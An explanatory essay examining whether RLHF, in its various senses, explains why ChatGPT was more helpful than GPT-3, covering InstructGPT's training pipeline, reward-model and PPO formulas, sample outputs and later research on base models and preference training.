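# Why RLHF is credited with making ChatGPT more helpful than earlier GPT models

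## The claim and three meanings of "RLHF" in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of what it produces. It became widely known through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and that had about 100 million monthly users two months later. OpenAI had offered similar language models to software developers since 2020, but ChatGPT was far easier to use, and researchers, journalists and lecturers usually credit RLHF for the difference. Whether this causal claim holds depends a good deal on what they mean by "RLHF" and "helpful".

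The argument involves three OpenAI systems. GPT-3, introduced in May 2020, is a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers could use it through OpenAI's programming interface, or API. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training to follow written instructions. OpenAI released it to developers in January 2022 and described it in a paper that March. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web page with a chat box. It was built on a model from the later GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022.

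### Base models, demonstrations and comparisons

All of these systems began with pretraining. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. During pretraining, engineers run the model over a very large body of text from websites, books and code, and adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (print edition July 2026) gives an example from a much newer base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly gives George W. Bush's name, but then continues with unrelated material about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and finally the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that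 has had further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, and stops.

Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, on a much smaller set of data that people have chosen for a purpose. People can contribute demonstrations or comparisons. An InstructGPT author explained the difference in an interview with Arize, a company that makes monitoring software for AI systems, using stories about frogs as an example. In a demonstration, a person writes a frog story in French, and the model learns to mimic the words. In a comparison, people read existing frog stories and state which they prefer. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from the course that goes with the textbook, gives another example of a comparison. The task is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and adds that shorter, blue wavelengths scatter more than longer ones, while the other ends with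 "it's basically just physics". The rater picks the answer about scattering and doesn't have to write an ideal one.

Demonstrations are easy to train on because the model can learn from good answers to requests by next-word prediction, as in pretraining. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Comparisons need a different method because "this answer is better than that one" is not a text to imitate. OpenAI's engineers therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

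### How people put the claim

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, using "the same methods as InstructGPT" with slight differences in data collection. OpenAI claimed less for RLHF than many later accounts do. The only benefit it expressly credited to RLHF in the announcement was a substantial reduction in harmful and untruthful outputs, which is not the same as making a chatbot more helpful.

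The popular version appeared a few months later. In March 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an article in MIT Technology Review, called RLHF "ChatGPT's secret sauce". Heaven had interviewed four people who worked on the system, and two of them came close to a causal claim about usability. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told him that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, also said that the model was not fundamentally more capable, but that OpenAI had brought it closer to what people wanted to do with it. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasted ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta had released two weeks earlier and that drew many complaints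 about invented facts. According to the newspaper, both bots ran on the same fundamental technology, and the new technique for sharpening it set OpenAI's apart.

Lecturers still teach the story this way, although they credit different things. Park (2026), in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a guest lecture at Georgia Tech in April 2026, opens with the dates 2020 and 2022 and the question "What happened?", then answers "Post-training!", which means everything engineers do to a model after pretraining. Yang, in *Lecture 7* of Stanford's course on language processing, describes ChatGPT as "Instruction Finetuning + RLHF", where instruction fine-tuning is supervised training on requests paired with good answers. Lambert names RLHF alone as the technique that "enabled the massive success of the release of ChatGPT". The three may agree on the facts and differ only in what they count as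 RLHF.

### The whole pipeline, the preference stage, or any human judgement

In its broad sense, "RLHF" means the whole pipeline: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then the reward model, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI used the term this way in its launch announcement, where the account of how it applied RLHF begins with demonstrations, whole conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. Lambert likewise counts training a model that can follow questions as the first step of the RLHF pipeline. The New York Times went further, summing up the technique in a subheading as "hand-tailored examples from well-educated workers", which fits demonstrations much better than comparisons.

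In its narrow sense, RLHF covers only the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows. The InstructGPT author had this sense in mind in the Arize interview. He called the model that predicts people's preferences "the meat of the method" and described demonstrations as useful for getting started but not strictly required. Yang's plus sign also implies the narrow sense, because it separates RLHF from the step it is added to.

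"RLHF" is also used loosely for almost any training on judgements of answers. Lambert notes that in everyday use the word has become a synonym for several overlapping approaches. One of them is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. One of Yang's slides is titled "Open source RLHF is now mostly (not RL)". Lambert also points out that much of the feedback now comes from other AI models instead of humans. The loose sense matters little for ChatGPT in 2022, since OpenAI used both human rankings and PPO, but it does matter for evidence, because a later experiment "on RLHF" may have tested a method that OpenAI never applied to ChatGPT.

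Writers switch between these senses within a single document. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes in its abstract a model fine-tuned with supervised learning and then "further" fine-tuned with RLHF, so RLHF there means only the last stage. Its introduction describes using RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 and refers the reader to a diagram of all three steps, including the demonstrations.

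The credit is easiest to defend in the broad sense. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT models that had the same architecture and differed only in being fine-tuned on human data. Their raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. (Park mistakenly attaches that figure to a far smaller InstructGPT, which raters also preferred to GPT-3.) Because this comparison tests the whole pipeline, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the demonstrations, and so it cannot by itself support the narrow claim. That requires comparing a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after the preference stage as well. Ouyang and colleagues ran such a comparison for InstructGPT, but OpenAI's launch announcement contains none for ChatGPT.

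The loose sense makes the claim too vague to be easily wrong. If every use of human judgement counts as RLHF, almost any explanation of ChatGPT's success that mentions people supports the claim. The narrow sense is more useful for an argument about causes, because it refers to the part that supervised fine-tuning lacks. "Preference-based fine-tuning" can then refer to the wider family that includes DPO, and "fine-tuning" to everything after pretraining.

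### What "helpful" means

Ouyang and colleagues borrow a framework in which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model should "help the user solve their task". It should follow instructions and infer what the user intends when the instruction is only implicit, for instance when a prompt gives a few worked examples and leaves the next one blank, or gives a question followed by "A:". Helpfulness in this sense means that an answer fits what the user wanted, and it is easy to confuse with several related qualities.

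Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, such as a carefully built prompt. A capable model can still be unhelpful. Llama's continuation about the president in 2006, for example, contains the fact the user wanted, but the user would have to search for it. Schulman relied on the same distinction when he told Heaven that the benchmark scores had hardly moved but people found it easier to get what they wanted.

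Truthfulness is a separate matter from following instructions. In its launch announcement for ChatGPT, OpenAI compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then answered the question as a hypothetical. InstructGPT's response follows the instruction, if woodenly, but it is false. The two goals can also conflict. OpenAI reports in the same announcement that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

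Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict openly, since the most helpful response to a dangerous request may be the most harmful one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The preference rates that people quote as proof of helpfulness therefore come from raters who were told to give other criteria more weight when they conflicted with helpfulness. Such conflicts probably didn't arise very often on ordinary requests, as most of the prompts asked for things like stories, ideas and rewrites.

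ChatGPT's popularity is the weakest evidence about which training step was responsible for its appeal. A hundred million users are good evidence that people liked something about the product, but Leike said of its viral spread, "we don't understand. We don't know." ChatGPT was also free and ran in a browser, and according to Heaven, OpenAI had never pitched the earlier versions to the public.

### The four parts of the claim

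With "helpful" fixed in this way, the full claim that RLHF made ChatGPT more helpful than earlier GPT models breaks down into four statements, and each could be false while the others are true:

- Fine-tuning, rather than more or better pretraining, made the difference.
- The preference stage added something that supervised training on examples would not have added.
- What researchers found for InstructGPT holds for ChatGPT too.
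- The preferences of raters measure how much a model helps its users.

Someone who uses "RLHF" in the narrow sense needs all four statements, but the broad sense doesn't require the one about the preference stage.

The statement about fine-tuning is well supported for InstructGPT, which kept the same base model. It is less well supported for ChatGPT, which was built on GPT-3.5, an updated GPT-3, so some of what users noticed in 2022 may have come from the update. However, Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, which is evidence against giving the update all the credit.

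Even Lambert, a firm advocate of RLHF, leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the preference stage. He rejects the view, common in 2023, that instruction tuning is enough, and regards RLHF and related methods as a core stage that developers cannot easily skip. But he credits supervised fine-tuning with getting a model to respond reliably in a question-and-answer format, and RLHF with making those responses warm and engaging, as people now expect. If GPT-3's main problem was that it did not answer at all, then on this view much of the improvement came from the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning.

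The step from InstructGPT to ChatGPT seems small, since OpenAI describes the two as siblings. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team had used a similar method, added some conversational data and tuned the process a bit, and that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". InstructGPT had also been trained with RLHF, so the mere use of RLHF cannot explain why ChatGPT did better on the question about Columbus. The name "InstructGPT" is also used for different models. Heaven describes it as a version of GPT-3.5, and Fedus said that it shared its underlying language model with ChatGPT, but the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested were versions of GPT-3.

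The raters were contractors judging answers to prompts written mostly by other people. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater's interpretation of a prompt could differ from what the user intended. Raters also have their own tastes. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, while a user in a hurry may well have wanted a short one.

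## Why GPT-3 was capable but hard to use

Pretraining trained GPT-3 to continue documents, so it treated a user's request as the opening of one. On the web, the text after a request is often not a reply to it. "Write a short story about a dragon" might appear on a teacher's worksheet, followed by another exercise, or in a forum post by a pupil who wants help with homework. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike described GPT-3 as guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

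An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone types a bare question, and the model continues it as an exercise list with probability 0.5, as a forum post with probability 0.3 and as a question-and-answer page with probability 0.2. Suppose also that an answer follows in 5 per cent of the exercise lists, 30 per cent of the forum posts and 90 per cent of the question-and-answer pages. The chance that the user gets an answer is

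0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.295,

or about 30 per cent. Now the user puts a few solved questions in front of the real one, which makes a few-shot prompt. The text looks much more like a question-and-answer page, and the weights move to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85:

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.7975.

The chance of an answer is now about 80 per cent, although the model's parameters, and the knowledge of the subject stored in them, haven't changed. A real model doesn't keep a list of three page types, and good examples would probably also raise the chance of an answer within each type.

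People who used GPT-3 through the API learned to write prompts as text for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues give fictional but realistic samples of what users sent to each model. Someone who wanted names for a baby would give GPT-3 a heading, two names and the number 3 with nothing after it. Someone who wanted a simple summary would paste in the passage, say that their second grader had asked what it meant, and finish with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". This prompt is an anecdote that the summary would naturally complete, rather than a request. With InstructGPT, the user could write "Summarize this for a second-grade student". Plain instructions were so uncommon among the prompts sent to GPT-3 that OpenAI had to ask contractors to write some before it could train the first InstructGPT model.

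### What the two models wrote

Ouyang and colleagues show several outputs from the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT side by side, with no helpful text added before the prompt. The first four rows below come from their paper. The moon-landing example comes from *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's blog post announcing InstructGPT.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
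|---|---|---|
| Write a short story in French about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece | Three more story prompts in French, none of them about a frog | A story in French about the frog |
| What is the purpose of the list C in this program? | Four multiple-choice options | An explanation in prose, not quite correct |
| Why is it important to eat socks after meditating? | More questions and answers, on socks and the taste of enlightenment | Several theories about the benefits, and a note that no hard evidence supports them |
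| What happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed? | The ball bounces off, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet | Nobody can predict it accurately, followed by a list of factors and possible outcomes |
| Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences | Four more requests to explain things, such as gravity and evolution | People went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back |

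Ouyang and colleagues cherry-picked the prompts in their paper to illustrate certain behaviours, but not the outputs. The samples therefore show what GPT-3's failures looked like but give little evidence of how common they were. For list C, they add that GPT-3 answers the question about 50 per cent of the time, so a user who got the multiple-choice options could have tried again.

The French example is good evidence that GPT-3 had more ability than its reply suggests. Its three new prompts are in French, and they involve the games of the gods, an adventure in a distant era and an imaginary friend who makes time travel possible. The model had picked up the language, the genre and much of the theme, and then it continued the worksheet. The moon-landing sample follows the same pattern. (Axios reports Leike as saying that GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, but in the sample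 that OpenAI published it explains none of them and only lists further requests.)

Two samples from the appendix to the InstructGPT paper complicate the comparison. When the frog prompt was in Swedish, GPT-3 again produced more prompts, this time in Swedish, while InstructGPT told the story mostly in English but kept the Swedish word for "frog". In the other sample, the prompt was a program followed by the label "Description:", and GPT-3 correctly identified the program as a prime sieve and explained in a sentence how it finds prime numbers. The label clearly calls for a description, whereas a question about list C looks like an exam question. There is only one sample of each, but the difference suggests that GPT-3 had more trouble with the form of the request than with the code.

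The questions about socks and the cannonball show a different kind of failure. GPT-3 did answer the one about the cannonball and the pumpkin, but its answer was nonsense. InstructGPT also did badly on both questions. It accepted that eating socks after meditation might be important, and it hedged about what would happen to the pumpkin, although Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. In these samples, fine-tuning did more to get the model to attempt the task than to improve its answers.

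GPT-3 might have done better on such questions with a suitable prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that the samples don't fully reflect its ability to answer questions. In July 2022 the programmer Simon Willison shared a prompt that told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer real ones. But he didn't specify the version, and OpenAI had by then made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, so his prompt may not be evidence of what the base model could do.

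### Adding a capability or making it easier to reach

OpenAI thought that fine-tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. It reasoned that fine-tuning could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data that pretraining did. The figures in the InstructGPT paper are consistent with this. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

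This makes it implausible that InstructGPT learned French or the history of the moon landing from its fine-tuning. But a small budget might still teach a narrow skill, so the argument isn't decisive. A better test is to give the base model and the tuned model the same well-built prompt. If fine-tuning only made existing abilities easier to use, the two should perform almost equally well.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of this kind on GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. The few-shot prompts included model answers and explanations from a similar exam. The example printed in the report begins with the heading "ANSWER KEY" and a line announcing the answers to the exam's problems, so the most natural continuation is a correct answer. OpenAI had also refined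 its procedure on practice exams before running the final ones.

With that set-up, the test is informative about capability but shows almost nothing about ease of use, because the researchers had worked out how to prompt the models before asking either one a question. OpenAI described this problem in its GPT-4 launch post, saying that the base model "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer the questions". The same post credits the model's capabilities mainly to pretraining and adds that RLHF lowers exam scores unless the developers actively work to prevent it.

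The exam result covers only multiple-choice questions. For written answers, OpenAI mostly used plain instructions, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says probably favours the RLHF model. RLHF also changed some other results considerably. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it did much better than GPT-3.5 after RLHF. The base model was also well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training weakened that match. So RLHF left exam knowledge about the same, but it changed more than the format of the answers.

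### Base models with better sampling

Since the exam comparison in 2023, researchers have re-examined what base models can do without further training. Most of the newer work compares them with models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. This training doesn't use human preferences, so the studies apply to RLHF only by analogy.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how they sampled text from a model. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to both versions. It raises the probabilities to the fourth power, so a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, this raised the score on a set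 of 500 competition problems from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5 per cent. The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone, a standard way to make a model favour its most likely next tokens, raised the score to 69.0 per cent, so the new method accounts for only part of the gain.

Helpfulness barely improved. Karan and Du also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's replies to 805 everyday requests with replies from GPT-4 Turbo. The maths model's win rate rose from 1.61 to 2.88 per cent, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, rose from 7.05 to 8.59 per cent. One reason may be that the most likely continuation of a request is not necessarily a reply to it. In the worked example, if the sampler raised the three page-type weights for the bare question to the fourth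 power and rescaled them, the weight of the exercise list would rise from 0.5 to about 0.87, and the chance of an answer would fall from 30 to about 10 per cent. This is only a rough analogy, because the real sampler works on whole texts rather than page types, and the AlpacaEval scores did rise slightly.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same sampling method gave no consistent gain on harder problems from the AIME competition. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0 per cent of 120 problems on an average attempt, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3 per cent. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", whereas the base model often started calculating at once or continued the formatting of the prompt. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", and changing nothing else, raised its score to 13.2 per cent,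 an increase about a third as large as the gain from training. Starting with that word apparently led the model to produce a more useful kind of text.

The opening word alone was not enough. Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time, and let the base model write the rest. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Using the base model's own first choice at those points recovered much less, so the information about which token to choose came from the trained model. This makes it hard to separate having an ability from being able to use it, because the base model could write about 96 per cent of a good solution but, without help, often chose the wrong token at the remaining points.

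Reinforcement learning can probably also add abilities in some conditions. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), it lets a model solve problems that the base model fails to solve in 128 attempts, but only if pretraining included little of the task and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on early pretraining checkpoints improved a model's results on school maths problems even when it had 32 attempts at each, which goes against the view that such training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Web text heavily covers most of what InstructGPT's training prompts asked for, so if the first result carries over to training on human preferences, InstructGPT's training would mainly have made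 existing abilities easier to use.

Base models are still hard to use. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that base versions of Meta's models do not reliably follow a chat format or produce structured output. In a forecasting experiment, the researchers had to give these models a series of numbers to continue instead of asking for a forecast.

### An ability that only experts can reach

One could object that the distinction between being capable and being easy to use is meaningless. If GPT-3 could explain the moon landing to a child only when someone who understood language models wrote the prompt, then for most people it could not do so. The work behind the InstructGPT paper gives this objection some support. To find a good prefix for GPT-3, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, who both worked on the paper, held a contest in which each spent an hour experimenting with the model, and the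 reward model's scores decided the winner. Few people would put that much work into asking an everyday question.

The objection seems right about helpfulness, because the user who needs help types a bare question. In the worked example, that user has a 30 per cent chance of getting an answer, however well an expert could do. Repeated sampling has a similar limit, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is correct.

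But the distinction still matters for explaining what changed. If GPT-3 had lacked the knowledge, no prompt would have helped, and OpenAI would have needed more pretraining or a great deal of new data. If GPT-3 had the knowledge, a smaller intervention could be enough, and it need not be RLHF. Users don't have to know how to write prompts, either. One sample GPT-3 prompt in the InstructGPT paper begins by describing a conversation with an AI assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". A developer could write that text once and have a chat box add it, unseen, before each user's questions. Testing would be needed to show how much of InstructGPT's advantage such a prompt could have supplied, though raters still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the prefix that won the contest.

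## How training on comparisons works and why it could help

The method behind InstructGPT is older than GPT-3. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. A goal written as a formula can lead to bad behaviour if the formula is slightly wrong, so they had people choose the better of two behaviours and used a program to infer the goal from those choices. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used the method to train language models to continue text in a particular style and to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT on a much wider range of requests.

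### Learning from written answers

In the first step, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one answer is

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the contractor's answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. The logarithms are natural, so a token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

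Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop, but they continued because the reward model's scores and the raters' preferences kept rising. They used the reward model's scores to pick the final supervised model, so the comparisons had already slightly influenced the supervised baseline for InstructGPT.

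### Turning choices into scores

For the second step, a rater ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, most of them written by supervised models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The reward model starts as a supervised language model without its final layer, the part that produces token probabilities. In its place, the engineers add an output that gives a single number, the score. For each prompt the loss is

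loss(θ) = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, and r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x. In each pair, y⁺ is the answer that the rater ranked higher and y⁻ is the other one. The fraction in front turns the sum over all the pairs into an average, so a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. The logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), converts a difference in scores into a probability.

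Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the scores further apart. If the rater prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other nearly three times as hard.

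Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction as any other two scores that differ by 1, because the formula uses only the difference. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. It also had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together during training. When the engineers shuffled the pairs as if they were unrelated, each answer contributed to many separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

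Giving every answer one score assumes that preferences are consistent, but a group's preferences may not be. Imagine three raters who rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that differences between raters often produce such circles, although they use the standard formula for most of their analysis.

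### Optimising against the scores

In the third step, no person judges anything. The supervised model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. PPO then makes the tokens of answers that scored better than expected more probable and those of disappointing answers less probable, while limiting how far any single update can go. A further network, which starts as a copy of the reward model, estimates what score to expect. Training as a whole tries to maximise

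objective(φ) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

The language model's parameters are φ, and E means an average. In the first average, x is a prompt from customers and y is an answer that the model has just written. The model in training gives this answer with probability π(y | x), and the supervised model would give it with probability π₀(y | x). The logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) is positive when training has made the answer more likely. Its average over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

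In the second average, z is a piece of text from the pretraining data, and γ sets how much predicting such text well counts in training. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because training on the reward alone had made the model worse at some public language tests. They call the version without the term "PPO" and the version with it "PPO-ptx". "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

To see what the penalty does, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without the pretraining term, the best possible distribution has an exact formula, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) credits to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO. The formula multiplies each starting probability by e raised to the power of reward/β, then rescales the products to add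 up to 1. With β = 1, the three products are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74 before rescaling.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Answer C has the highest reward, but with β = 1 it is still slightly less likely than B after training because it started out much rarer. Always giving answer C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for a total of −0.30. Not training would give a total of 0.50, and the distribution in the table gives 0.77. Halving β halves the penalty for any given change in the probabilities, and C becomes the usual answer.

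The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers that the supervised model was likely to write. Its scores for very different answers may be badly wrong, and without the penalty PPO would train the model to write answers whose scores are too high. A real run only approximates the formula, since PPO uses a limited number of samples and the network can't represent every distribution.

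The formula also shows a limit of this stage. Training multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with a starting probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 2 would rise only to about 0.0003 when β is 1. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes preference training on a model's own output as reshaping behaviour more than extending it. A base model that nearly always continues a request as if it were part of a worksheet would give the raters few real answers to rank, which is a good practical reason to begin with demonstrations.

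For ChatGPT, OpenAI applied the same steps to conversations. Trainers could look at a model's suggestions while they wrote the demonstrations. For the comparisons, OpenAI picked chatbot messages at random from conversations with trainers, sampled several alternatives for each and had trainers rank them. It repeated the process several times, using a reward model and PPO in each round.

### Judging may be easier than writing

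The most common argument for comparisons is that recognising the better of two poems takes less skill than writing a good one. A model that perfectly imitated a contractor's poems would write no better than the contractor, but training on the contractor's comparisons could help it write better ones.

Training on comparisons helps only if the model sometimes writes a better answer than the contractor would. Suppose it does so one time in ten. If the rater sees nine answers, the chance that at least one is better than the contractor's is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent, and the rater only has to recognise it. The reward model must then learn from such choices a standard that also works for prompts whose answers nobody has ranked.

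The main weakness of this argument is that judging an answer can be as hard as writing one. John Schulman discussed the problem in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, reported by The Decoder, a news site about AI. Long answers often mix right and wrong information, and a program may contain one error in a hundred lines. Raters may lack what they need to check a statement, so they approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right". The argument is therefore much stronger for relevance, tone and format than for facts. It fits InstructGPT fairly well, because most of its prompts asked for writing and ideas.

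A version of this argument also applies to models. OpenAI used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters to train a language model with 175 billion, both to save computation and because training a larger reward model could be unstable. But this arrangement only makes sense if a small model can judge answers it could not have written.

### Getting more out of the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues turn this idea into a theory of when reinforcement learning should beat direct training. They start from the finding that, in published experiments, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning usually works better than direct training such as DPO. In theory the extra steps should add nothing, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that produced it, and sampling new answers from the language model adds none.

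They first prove that the two methods give the same result if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences. The worked example above shows why. If raters prefer the first of two answers 73 per cent of the time, the reward model learns a score difference of 1. If there is no reference model and a bonus for varied answers replaces the KL penalty, the optimal language model gives the first answer e times the probability of the second, or 0.73 against 0.27. Direct training also fits the probabilities that best predict the raters' choices, which are again 0.73 and 0.27.

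If real training behaved like this, any advantage of InstructGPT over its supervised version would come from the comparison data, and DPO could have produced it too. The credit would then belong to preference-based fine-tuning in general. The theorem compares two ways of using the same preferences, so it doesn't imply that demonstrations would have done as well.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on a summarisation task with the open Pythia language models. They kept the starting model, the human comparisons and the training algorithm the same. They trained one model directly on the comparisons with DPO. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The second method did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO,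 without new human data.

Their preferred explanation is that a model that judges text well can be simpler than one that writes it well. A simpler judge takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the language models that would be best according to some simple judge, while direct training searches among all language models. If that is right, the advantage of reinforcement learning should disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing.

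They built two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and the second method gained at most about one percentage point. In the other, summaries were scored on their overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to have that summary stored, and a model that had it stored could simply write it out. The second method gained nothing on this task. They also found that in ordinary summarisation, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good answers almost as well as one of the same size, which fits OpenAI's choice of a small reward model.

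This is good evidence, but it covers only one task and one family of models. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, so that result alone would be weak evidence. The overlap test is more convincing because a second pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly, which means the model still had room to improve. The experiments also used DPO in place of PPO throughout, so they support learning a separate reward model and applying it to fresh answers, but they provide little evidence about PPO itself. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the alternatives.

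Work on mathematics suggests that judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports limited success in training a model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge its own answers. Using the resulting judge as a reward model did not improve the model's answers. The judge in the main experiments had 32 billion parameters. Checking a mathematical answer without a reference solution may require most of the work of solving the problem, whereas noticing that a summary has missed the point is fairly easy.

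### Training on the model's own answers

During supervised fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token of text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake at each token, the chance of at least one in 100 tokens is about 63 per cent, and the demonstrations contain few examples of how to continue after one. Lecture slides from the University of Southern California list this problem, called "exposure bias", among the limitations of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning avoids it by having the model write whole answers during training.

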